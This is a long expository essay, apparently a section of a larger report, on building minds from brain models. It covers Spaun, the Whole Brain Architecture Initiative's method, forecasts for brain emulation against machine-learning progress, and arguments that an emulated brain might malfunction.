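DeepMind's team described experience replay as biologically inspired, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had published the technique in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's finding. Engineers may have taken the idea seriously partly because of evidence from the brain, but they didn't need that evidence to come up with it. Replay also improves a single learning system and doesn't help join several into a mind.

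### Spaun: one model, eight tasks

Eliasmith and colleagues (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, joined models of several brain systems into one, called Spaun. It has 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and, according to *BioSpaun* (2016), about 8 billion connections. It looks at images of digits and symbols through a fixed eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm that has mass and length. Without any change to the model between tasks, it can:

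- copy a digit in the original handwriting;
- recognise a digit;
- learn which of three options pays best;
- repeat a list;
- count on from a number;
- answer questions about a list;
- apply a rule inferred from examples;
- complete a pattern like those in an intelligence test.

Spaun consists of three hierarchies (for vision, movement and working memory) that compress or expand information, a mechanism for selecting actions, and five subsystems for tasks such as evaluating rewards and extracting relations. The team assigned each part to brain areas using published evidence. They then specified what each part should compute and used the Neural Engineering Framework to calculate connection strengths that would make spiking neurons compute it. In his talk *How to build a brain* (2023), Eliasmith compares the framework to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's instructions into machine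 code. Spaun's builders therefore worked down through Marr's levels, and they also chose to imitate some of the brain's hardware.

The parts communicate through "semantic pointers", patterns of firing that stand for lists of numbers. Suppose Spaun has to remember the digits 2, 7 and 4. The visual hierarchy compresses the 784 pixel values of each image into 50 numbers, and another subsystem converts these into the pattern for a concept, such as TWO. Working memory then binds each concept to its position and adds the results together:

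M = TWO ⊗ P1 + SEVEN ⊗ P2 + FOUR ⊗ P3

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which combines two lists of n numbers into a third list of the same length:

(x ⊗ y)ₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ y₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎, with k − j counted modulo n

M therefore takes up no more room than a single digit. To recall the second item, the network combines M with an approximate inverse of P2. This gives a noisy version of SEVEN, which the network matches to the nearest stored concept. Longer lists add more noise, and the model makes more mistakes on them, as people do.

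A model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, controls this flow of information. It calculates how useful each possible action would be in the current state and opens the route for the most useful one. After the cue for the list task, it lets each new digit pass from vision into working memory. When a question mark appears, it sends the stored items to the motor system, which turns each one into a path for the pen and then into forces on the arm.

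Spaun's scores were often close to human ones. It recognised 94 per cent of unfamiliar handwritten digits, against about 98 per cent for people. On rapid list recall, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the range the team predicted from 40 simulated participants. This match is more impressive because the team set the four time constants that govern the model's dynamics from physiological measurements, without fitting them to the behaviour. On the intelligence-test patterns, Spaun's adjusted score was 88 per cent, against 89 per cent for people. But the human figure covers only the 5 of the test's 36 items that use the relevant kind of rule, and Spaun saw strings of digits instead of the test's drawings. The result is good for one type of reasoning but is weak evidence about general intelligence.

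Spaun was severely limited. It couldn't learn a completely new task, move its eye or direct its attention, and its concepts hardly went beyond the digits 0 to 9. Its connections changed only in the reward task. The team added that Spaun explained little about how such a system develops from birth. Simulating one second took hours, according to SciTechDaily.

BioSpaun later added more complex neurons to Spaun. Feng-Xuan Choo, a member of the original team, rebuilt Spaun for his doctoral thesis, *Spaun 2.0*, which describes a model with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. The new version handles colour images, adapts when an unfamiliar force pushes on its arm, and follows general instructions. Following instructions extends its range most, since a user can specify new combinations of operations it already has, though this is still well short of learning a new skill. The model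 has about one neuron for every 13,000 in a human brain, yet it does more than simulations thousands of times larger, such as the Digital Twin Brain, whose builders did not design it to perform tasks.

### Designing software from anatomy

Eliasmith's team chose Spaun's parts themselves. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit organisation founded in 2015, wants a systematic way to derive the parts from anatomy, so that many teams can build them separately. Its stated purpose is to support research towards AI with human-like abilities by studying the architecture of the entire brain (Arakawa and Yamakawa, *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*).

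The method, described in detail in *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021), uses two diagrams. The first is an anatomical diagram of groups of neurons, each of one type and in one region, and the fibre bundles between them. The second is a software design in which every component corresponds to a circuit in the anatomical diagram and every link to a fibre bundle. Yamakawa chose this intermediate level of detail because naming only large regions would constrain the design too little, while including the chemistry inside cells would make it unmanageable.

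Designers start by mapping the anatomy of a brain region and deciding what the region does. They then divide that job into smaller functions in as many ways as the anatomy allows, and reject any division that conflicts with evidence from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. In Yamakawa's example, the region is the basal ganglia and its job is learning from reward. The design represents one group of cells in the striatum, the main entry point to the basal ganglia, as a component that calculates the value of actions. It represents the dopamine cells of the substantia nigra as a component that calculates the prediction error, which is the quantity in brackets in the formula for Q. A programmer can write both components without knowing any neuroscience.

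Joining the components is difficult because modules that learn often behave differently from what their designer expected, especially when several learn at once. Yamakawa therefore recommends starting with simple rule-based placeholders and replacing them with learning modules one at a time. He also expects separate teams to build programs for separate tasks, each of which will fail outside its own task. If two programs contain a component for the same brain circuit, developers can merge those components so that the system uses what it learned in one task for the other. They can use the anatomical diagram to identify which components to merge.

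The first design made with the method placed path integration, the ability to track one's position from one's movements, in the entorhinal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) applies the approach to the hippocampus and its neighbours. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) proposes extending such models, which learn by predicting their own input, to the entire brain, so that all the modules share a mathematical form. The University of Tokyo's Japanese-language announcement of the method (2021) lists the stages of work as diagrams of the whole brain, then a first integrated program, then a long period of merging and tuning.

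By 2024 the Initiative had compiled the anatomical data for a whole brain. Its *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023, revised 2024) explains that the cortex is based on humans and other apes, and the deeper regions mainly on rodents. The functional diagrams are less complete, and the guide warns that there is "little guarantee" that any of them matches the real brain.

### Recent attempts at integration

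Many recent designs assign a language model to each brain function. The Modular Agentic Planner, from *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), has modules that break a task into steps, propose actions, check for errors, predict results, judge them and coordinate the work. Its designers liken the error checker to the anterior cingulate cortex, and the predictor and evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) credits the planner with strong results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and on PlanBench, a set of planning problems. But it is expensive to run and did less well with a smaller language model. Such a system gets its general knowledge from the language models, and the brain-like arrangement helps to organise that knowledge.

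Other teams have built the modules from smaller learning systems. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) joins reflex-like responses to cues, habits and deliberate planning in a simulated agent, with an arbiter that decides which controls behaviour. *HiBerNAC* (2025) describes a robot controller with a memory module modelled on the hippocampus and an error-correcting module modelled on the cerebellum. *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) adds counterparts of the thalamus, hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal cortex to a small version of the kind of network behind language models. Five of its variants had different modules and different connections between the two halves of the system, but the halves never took on different roles in any of them, so adding a brain-like part does not automatically produce brain-like organisation. The test used a small artificial task, and the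 paper calls the miniature brain incomplete.

Large models are a harder test of whether brain structure helps. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) used seven large-scale human brain networks to guide the training of specialised components inside models that handle several kinds of input. The benefit was greatest where the original models had most room to improve. But the main experiments used only one training run per condition, and according to the paper, larger tests are needed to determine whether the brain-based guidance improves accuracy on its own.

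It's also easy to overestimate a system from the names of its parts. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) examined the code of 25 modules in one AI agent. The "global workspace", named after a theory of consciousness, used a fixed table of importance scores. A module for coordinating the hemispheres drew a random number to represent originality. Two others, for neuromodulation and attention, contained real algorithms but weren't connected to the working system. A 15-stage "brain layer" pipeline ended in a single call to a language model and never read seven of the results it had calculated. The audit covers only one agent, but it would be useful to check the code of any system described as joining brain functions in the same way, to see whether each module computes what its name suggests and whether the rest of the system uses the result.

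Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, describe a field that has models of the brain's machinery and models of the mind's abilities, but no principled way to connect them. They want to assemble models from standard modules with realistic wiring and dynamics, then train them on tasks. They do not expect a fully functional, autonomous whole-brain model within ten years, and they allow that the idea "may be a fantasy". They want a model that reproduces brain signals as well as abilities, which is more than brain-systems simulation requires, so an engineer who wants only the abilities could succeed sooner.

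### Objections to building a mind from parts

A common objection is that brains have no clearly separate parts to copy. Evolution didn't design the brain from a list of functions, and in most regions a neuron's activity mixes several kinds of information. For example, Spaun assigns working memory mainly to the prefrontal cortex, but Senden and colleagues describe a model by Mejias and colleagues in which many of 30 macaque cortical areas hold a memory together. This ability came from the model's wiring and dynamics, without any training to remember.

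Yamakawa accepts that dividing a brain as if an engineer had built it may give poor results, but he replies that natural selection often leaves mechanisms with an identifiable purpose. Molaison's memory loss supports him, since an arbitrary division of the brain would not predict such a selective deficit. Modellers have also converged on some divisions. As *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) notes, the separately developed LEABRA model also uses the basal ganglia to control what enters prefrontal memory. (They read the same neuroscience, so the agreement isn't wholly independent.)

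Specialisation can also emerge in training. Senden and colleagues cite a network by Weidler and colleagues whose areas have connections and relative sizes based on the brain's frontal and parietal areas. As the network learned to manipulate objects, one area came to handle abstract goals and another the sequence of movements, although nobody had assigned these roles. The objection therefore applies most strongly to designs that fix one function per module in advance. Designers can avoid it by letting functions spread across modules during training, but the more functions spread, the less the original division explains why the system works.

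Another objection is that nobody knows enough to write the specifications. Yamakawa agrees that neuroscientists have worked out the operating principles of only a few regions, but he offers his method as a way to proceed without them, using the anatomy, which is available for nearly the whole brain. Anatomy doesn't always show what a circuit is for, though. In an example from the Initiative's guide, two groups of neurons inhibit each other, and whichever receives the stronger input silences the other, wherever in the brain the circuit lies. Such a circuit could choose between actions, but it could also do other jobs, and the wiring alone doesn't show which one the brain uses it for. The guide recommends keeping several hypotheses for each region, and Senden and colleagues likewise expect a collection of models instead of one correct model.

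This uncertainty is serious for neuroscience but matters less for engineering, where a wrong theory of the amygdala is harmless if the module built on it does its job. Developers can test each module separately and keep whatever works. But a system built from guesses about the brain, even reasonable ones, loses the main advantage of using a brain as the model, which is the assurance that the complete design can produce intelligence.

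The most serious doubt is whether working parts, once joined, would amount to general intelligence. Some systems barely join their parts. Rathi's *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes a model of the auditory system by Lloyd Watts that could identify speakers and recognise speech at the same time, but couldn't combine the two results. Spaun joins its parts much better, because the same circuits serve all its tasks and its basal ganglia model recombines them as needed. It shows that a modular system can be flexible within a set of operations its builders supplied, but people also acquire operations that nobody gave them.

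Merging modules and training them together might supply that ability, and both Yamakawa and Senden's team plan to do so. It is unclear whether such training can also replace what a person learns in childhood. Spaun's builders pointed out that any joined system will find it difficult to keep learning while it runs without damaging what it can already do. Their evidence covers one simple case, in which Spaun learned which of three choices brought the most reward and its performance on its other seven tasks was unaffected.

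## Which route could lead to superhuman intelligence, and which sooner

The builders of a working emulation, or of a working set of joined brain systems, would have to improve it to reach superhuman intelligence. It would be much easier to improve parts they understood than a brain they had only copied. By late 2026, though, machine learning was well ahead of both routes.

### From a human-level emulation to a superhuman one

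The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from emulation to human-level AI in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.

He concludes that human-level AI will exist within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from building it.

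Chalmers defines a machine as a system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of organs other than the brain seem to. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. His conclusion about AI would then still hold, but whole-brain emulation would fail because it has to run on a computer. However, few neuroscientists accept Penrose's theory.

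Chalmers supports the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain by pointing out that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This is a good reason to think emulation is possible, but it is little help in predicting when it will happen, because simulating a brain atom by atom would take far more computing power than anyone expects to have. Emulation "before long" is plausible only if a much coarser model is enough. The worry that an emulated brain would malfunction is also a doubt about this premise, because a copy that can't think or act as a brain does isn't an emulation.

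The last premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour at least approximately and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Philosophers such as John Searle doubt that such a system would have a mind, but a machine that produced superintelligent work would change the world whether or not it had one.

So far the argument reaches only human-level AI. To go further, Chalmers assumes that people will create it by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, or by a method that soon leads to an extendible one. He admits that emulation isn't clearly extendible, because once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulation therefore needs a supplement, and he suggests faster hardware, large groups of emulations, modified brains, or using emulations to learn how to build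 another kind of AI.

He also assumes that more intelligent designers can design proportionately more intelligent successors. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th would be over 100 times as intelligent as the first designers. But the gains might shrink. Chalmers considers a case in which they halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. The total improvement then never exceeds about 21 per cent:

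1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Nobody knows which pattern successive generations of AI would follow, so a first step beyond human intelligence doesn't guarantee a large one.

### Speed, copying and editing

Running an emulation faster doesn't require anyone to understand how it works. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, and perhaps sometimes a million times faster. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience a year in 8 hours and 46 minutes.

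Current hardware falls far short of that. The Digital Twin Brain ran at 1/120 of biological speed on 14,000 graphics chips, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a more detailed memo that a writer known as djbinder prepared with the help of an AI model, puts the ceiling at about five times human speed.

The reason is that the chips have to work in step. Suppose the program updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before any can start the next. They then have 100 microseconds for each update at human speed, and 10 microseconds at ten times human speed. On 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the calculations alone take about 11 microseconds, so even ten times human speed is out of reach.

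| Speed relative to a human | Time for one subjective year | Time for each update |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 120 years | 12 milliseconds |
| 1 | 1 year | 100 microseconds |
| 5 | 73 days | 20 microseconds |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 0.1 microseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 0.1 nanoseconds |

Light travels only 30 metres in 0.1 microseconds, so a thousandfold speed-up would require a machine that is much more compact as well as faster. Purpose-built chips or a simpler neuron model could raise the maximum speed. Developers could also train an artificial neural network to imitate the emulation, and run that instead. But the network might no longer count as an emulation, and djbinder doubts it would stay faithful to the person over months or years.

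Even a very fast emulation might not be superhuman. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. An emulated mathematician running at 1,000 times human speed could spend 50 subjective years on a problem in 18 days. It would certainly solve some problems that defeat ordinary mathematicians, but might never have the idea needed to solve a harder one. The gain would be even smaller in experimental science, because a biologist who thinks faster still has to wait for cells to grow.

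Copying looks more powerful. Training one engineer takes decades, whereas the owner of an emulated engineer could start a thousand copies in an afternoon if the hardware were available, which it probably wouldn't be. Djbinder's memo estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. (This may be too low. The memo puts that state at 3 to 5 petabytes, and 20,000 H100s hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the central estimate seems to rely on compression.) At 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips the memo expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations. An hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Computing costs would have to halve five to eight times for the emulation to cost as little as the professional.

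More copies also bring diminishing returns. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson writes that where people have measured it, research progress looks more like a square root of the number of researchers than a straight line. On that rule, 100 copies of a scientist would make ten times the progress of one. Identical copies would presumably do worse than 100 different scientists, since they would share blind spots.

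Hanson was answering critics who expected emulated researchers to invent superior AI almost at once. They imagined a million excellent researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, who would finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. His square-root rule alone isn't enough to rebut this, because it would only lengthen the time to about eight hours. A better reply is that those researchers would need at least as much hardware as a trillion emulations running at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for that.

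Editing is the only one of these methods that could directly improve an emulation's thinking, and it is the hardest. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences already change how people think and feel. Djbinder argues that making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention, with effects that would be very hard to interpret. Hanson compares studying brain circuits to reading another programmer's "spaghetti code", which is too tangled to follow easily.

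Experimenters could make some progress by trial and error. They could save a copy of the emulation, change it, test it and go back to the saved version if the change did harm. This is far easier than experimenting on a living brain, but a change that improves someone's test scores may damage their judgement or sanity months later. Even at five times human speed, a ten-year trial would take two years. Each failed trial might also harm a conscious person.

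### Improving parts whose function is understood

A brain-systems simulation would be easier to improve because its builders would know what each part was for. For example, doubling the neurons in the simple hippocampus model doubles its capacity, and a programmer who needs only the storage can replace the network with ordinary computer memory. A system like Spaun could hold longer lists in working memory if its designers used more numbers to represent each concept. Chalmers expects AI made by programming or machine learning to be extendible, and brain-systems simulation uses both.

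Larger parts don't automatically make a better mind, though. A system with a vast memory still has to find what is relevant in it, and enlarging one module may just move the bottleneck to another. Hanson sees a deeper limit. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he describes the brain's "software" as a marvel of integration and abstraction. Human programmers rely more on separate modules, which are quicker to build but age faster, and he expects that making such software as good as brains at what brains do best would take unrealistically large investments.

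This is a reasonable objection to assembling a mind from hand-written modules. It is less convincing against systems that learn, because training can produce an integrated network that no programmer designed, as with large language models. Training the modules of a brain-systems simulation together could integrate them too, though their builders would understand them less well.

The routes are therefore difficult at different stages. A successful emulation would start at human level but would be hard to make more intelligent. A human-level system built from simulated brain systems would be much easier to improve, but nobody knows how to build one.

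### The case for emulation coming first

The argument for emulation arriving early is that its builders don't need a theory of intelligence. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* announcement for the 2007 roadmap meeting described emulation as a very hard project with a well-defined goal that seemed achievable by extrapolating from existing technology. Hanson made the same case in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, arguing that an emulator can run old software even if nobody understands how the software works. He listed three requirements for emulating brains (cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans, and models of every type of brain cell) and expected all of them to be met within roughly a century.

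Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by "ems", or emulated people, and assumes that they arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. He based that order on past progress, which suggested that ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries to match humans in a typical subfield. He also expected the em economy to double about every month, with ems experiencing a century or more during each doubling. That would require them to run about 1,200 times faster than people. At djbinder's ceiling of five times human speed, they would experience only five months per doubling.

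In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler rejects the comparison between emulating a brain and emulating old software. A software emulator is useful because it is fairly simple and most of the complexity is in the programs, which the programmer can copy without understanding them. Tyler thinks much of a brain's complexity is in the microscopic parts that an emulator would have to reproduce, and that nothing cleanly separates the program from the hardware. This makes the emulator much harder to write, but a scan would still be useful because the wiring contains a great deal of information that the builders wouldn't have to work out themselves.

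Tyler also compares emulation to building aeroplanes with flapping wings. Engineers learned from birds that flight was possible, but they didn't scan and copy one. He gives similar examples with submarines and fish, and with solar panels and leaves. He expects engineers to find simpler ways of making intelligent machines long before emulation works. He also thinks the organisations with the money to build such machines want something large and superhuman, not a person who needs a body. The comparison doesn't prove that a simpler way exists, but anyone who thinks emulation will come first has to explain why intelligence would be an exception.

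The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the roadmap, raised a different possibility in *Superintelligence*. Researchers working towards emulation might learn enough about the brain to build AI on some of its principles before they can emulate a whole brain. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser made the same point after a workshop in 2011. The roadmap is consistent with this, since it lists AI and pattern recognition among the uses for partial results. If Bostrom is right, work on emulation could bring brain-systems simulation to human level before emulation itself gets there.

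The prediction is plausible because the two kinds of research overlap. A team that would eventually be able to model a whole brain could probably model a piece of cortex much earlier, and engineers could adapt that piece without finishing the rest. So far, however, emulation research has contributed little to AI.

### What happened to the forecasts

Chalmers collected several predictions about machine intelligence. The table compares them with what happened and adds predictions by Chalmers himself, Hanson, and Ralph Merkle, an early analyst of emulation.

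| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | A machine far more intelligent than any person by 2000 | Wrong |
| Ralph Merkle | 1989 | A full map of a brain as large as a human's within a few decades | About 1 mm³ of human brain imaged |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | A self-reinforcing explosion of machine intelligence by 2021 | Wrong; he had already abandoned the estimate |
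| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030, based on when emulation would be possible | Still open for AI, very unlikely for emulation |
| David Chalmers | 2010 | Surprising before 2040, more likely than not before 2100 | Still open |
| Robin Hanson | 2016 | Emulation within about a century; other human-level AI in two to four centuries | Other AI has advanced much faster than he expected |

AI specialists were never very keen on emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) reports that Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. At conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas, 46 per cent of participants included emulation among their choices. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

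Machine learning has since advanced quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, for a model to succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In September, the AI company Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Those percentages rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they are less reliable than METR's figures.

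Superhuman intelligence may still be far off. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. But Hanson expected emulation to come first because he thought other AI would take centuries, and few people would now defend that estimate. One reader of *Researcher Returns Diminish* commented that it was past time to declare that the post had "aged badly". Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in a talk called *The Age of EM*. Parts of it could hold even if other AI comes first, since he argued in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that ems that arrived later could still compete with other software at many jobs. To do so, they would have to become far cheaper than djbinder expects.

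Forecasts for emulation itself are later and vaguer. In his book, Bostrom estimated that the necessary technologies would arrive very roughly in the middle of the century. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median estimate as 2064. In the Asimov Press essay, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, guessed at a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a first human one by the late 2040s, if emulation of smaller brains succeeds first. He said the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer.

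Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within ten, and sees essentially no overlap with these dates for emulation. That is too strong, because the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI is about the same as Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. But emulation would come first only if AI progressed as slowly as the median expert expects and emulation went about as well as in Schons's optimistic case.

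If AGI comes first, it could help finish developing whole-brain emulation, which would then be a product of very capable AI rather than a route to it. AI could trace neurons and design experiments, but people or robots would still have to grow cells, test the method on mice and slice a human brain. Djbinder estimates that this physical work would take at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year.

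Brain-systems simulation has also lost ground, but its builders can adopt machine learning, whereas people building a brain emulation can't without making the copy less faithful. Its best chance of contributing to superhuman intelligence is probably to supply ideas for something large models do badly, such as learning continuously without forgetting. Nobody has yet shown that a design based on the whole brain does better than one that simply uses more data and computing power.

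### Which route would be safer

Some people favour emulation because they think it would be safer, even if it is slower. Eth compares writing AGI from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a particular person. He ranks emulation as the safest and brain-inspired AI, which includes brain-systems simulation, as the most dangerous. A brain-inspired system would be hard to give chosen goals because it would share much of the brain's messiness, and it might lack human compassion. An emulation would also be messy, but it would start with a person's values. Eth draws safety as a J-shaped curve that first falls and then rises steeply as a system becomes more like a human brain. The curve illustrates his reasoning and is not based on measurements.

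Bostrom also regarded brain-inspired AI as the worst of the three, but he leaned towards building AI from scratch first. He thought such AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so humanity would have to face its arrival anyway, and developing emulation first would add another dangerous transition. Eth replies that emulated researchers could make the later transition to AI safer, because they could think faster than biological people and society could choose particularly ethical people to upload. He concedes that in an economy like the one Hanson describes, employers would select emulations for profitability rather than ethics.

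Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* gives similar reasons. Psychologists already know much about people, which would help choose whom to emulate, and many copies of fast emulations could monitor less humanlike systems. In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

These arguments depend on emulations being available early, fast and cheap. Djbinder doubts all three and questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI, since developers can inspect and test AI systems much more freely. Tyler thinks human minds are a poor choice in any case, because people are prone to anger and psychotic breaks.

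*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, turns Bostrom's point about partial success into an argument against the research itself. The essay accepts that a true emulation of a human could be very valuable. But it argues that a team would first have to learn how to emulate important parts of the brain, and that AI companies would use those partial results to build more powerful systems. Most projects would give the companies this dangerous knowledge but stop before producing the emulated person who was supposed to help. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make matters worse, since the result would be more capable but less human.

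In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the case against projects that aim at full emulation but defends mapping connectomes. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that would be dangerous to uncover, but that a map of the whole brain would add little to what smaller studies have already revealed about it. He believes human drives such as compassion come from thousands of small, varied groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. A connectome would help researchers find the important ones and so design AI with kinder motives. The essay's author replies that many people have justified risky research by its safety benefits, usually with bad results, and that funders have been poor at telling good projects from bad ones.

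Byrnes's defence depends on his unproven theory of how the brain is divided. The argument that emulation research does net harm doesn't establish how much that research would speed up AI. Djbinder estimates that an extra $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. If that is roughly right, the harm is small, but so is the benefit, because the same money would bring emulation forward by only about ten days.

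Eth's ranking also assumes that an emulation would be recognisably human. He thinks minor mistakes may be tolerable because brains are resilient to small disturbances. Djbinder is less confident and thinks it quite possible that uploading someone would produce a person who was "effectively drunk or insane".

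## The argument that an emulated brain would malfunction

Critics of emulation often fail to distinguish between the different ways an emulated brain could malfunction, and some include an outcome that isn't a malfunction. An emulated person who was effectively drunk or insane would still be thinking, though badly. Other emulations might fail before having any thoughts, or work well for a year and then decline. The table places each outcome on the roadmap's ladder, where rung 3 requires basic activity typical of the species, rung 4 requires the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and rung 5 requires activity like that of one particular brain.

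| Outcome | What happens in the emulation | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Firing dies away soon after the start | Fails rung 3 |
| Runaway activity | Excitation spreads until large groups of neurons fire together, as in a seizure | Fails rung 3 |
| Disordered thought | Overall activity looks normal, but perception, memory or reasoning is disturbed, as in delirium or psychosis | May pass rung 3, fails rung 4 |
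| Slow deterioration | The emulation works at first, then gets worse over days or years | Reaches rung 4, then falls off it |
| Divergence | The emulation works, but comes to think and act differently from the original person | Passes rung 4, may fail rung 5 |

All of these outcomes except divergence are malfunctions. Silence and runaway activity would probably show up within seconds of simulated time. Disordered thought would be harder to detect, because someone would have to talk to the emulation or test it, and slow deterioration would be harder still. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation could leave out the birth of new neurons if it only had to be faithful for a few days. They also note that neurons in adult brains grow and retract branches over months, and that some synapses change within hours or days. They think learning and adaptation probably depend on this remodelling.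 An emulation without it might pass every test in its first week and still be unable to adapt over the following year.

### The premises

None of the writers discussed below makes the whole case for malfunction. The following argument is a reconstruction, which joins objections that several of them have raised separately:

1. Whether a brain's activity stays within its working range depends on quantities that a scan does not fix.
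2. Ongoing activity, a body and surroundings also help to keep it in range, and a newly started copy lacks them.
3. In living brains, development tuned all these things to one another, and nothing else can do that work.

Therefore a brain built in a computer and switched on would probably malfunction.

The premise about scans is based on gaps in the data. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is unclear how much can be inferred about a synapse's strength from its shape. They also think an emulation would very likely need to include neuromodulators and ion channels that were undiscovered in 2008. They expect these to cause only minor difficulty, since modellers could treat them much like the known ones. They may be right about the programming, but researchers would still have to measure the newly discovered neuromodulators and channels.

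A toy calculation shows why such gaps could matter. Suppose each spike causes, on average, m further spikes a moment later. After n steps, activity has changed by a factor of mⁿ. If m is exactly 1, activity holds steady. If the builders make the synapses 5 per cent too strong, so that m is 1.05, activity grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. If they make them 5 per cent too weak, so that m is 0.95, less than 1 per cent of it remains. Real brains have inhibition and homeostatic regulation (the processes by which neurons adjust their own excitability and connections), which both push activity back towards normal. The premise therefore depends on evidence that an emulation would lack these corrections, or that they would be too weak or too slow.

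Errors could also disturb thought without silencing the brain or causing a seizure. A late-2009 blog post in The New Atlantis discussed an IBM simulation that news reports had compared to a cat's brain. Its author allowed that small errors in modelling neurons might cancel out as noise, because brains may be redundant enough to produce order from disorderly parts. But the errors might also add up to large differences in behaviour, as they can when a computer processor makes small but regular mistakes. A reader replied that neurons are so noisy that exact biological detail can't matter. The author answered that, even so, nobody knows which details are noise and safe to leave out.

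One premise of the argument is that an emulated brain would start without the activity, body and surroundings of a living one. A living brain has been active since before birth, and it constantly receives signals from the senses and chemicals from the blood. A scan of dead tissue preserves none of this. The builders can simulate a body and choose an initial state, so the copy lacks these things only until someone provides substitutes. How good the substitutes would have to be is a separate question.

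The argument depends on the premise that only development can tune a brain's parts to one another. Almost everyone accepts that development does tune them, but the claim that nothing else can is much stronger. Without that claim, the argument shows only that the builders have more to measure and adjust. The first emulation might well have a seizure, but the builders could stop it, change some values and start again, as engineers do with most complicated machines.

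How far each premise applies depends on the kind of emulated brain.

| Kind of brain | Quantities missing from the scan | Missing activity, body and surroundings | Development as the only tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an adult brain | Applies to whatever the scan leaves out | Applies until the builders supply substitutes | Applies only to tuning that the scan fails to capture, because the original did develop |
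| Brain assembled from average data | Applies in full, since the values come from many individuals | Applies, and there is no original state to restore | Applies in full |
| Emulation of an immature brain | Applies, and the rules of growth are missing too | Applies, and the right input has to arrive at the right age | Doesn't count against it, provided that the simulated development works |

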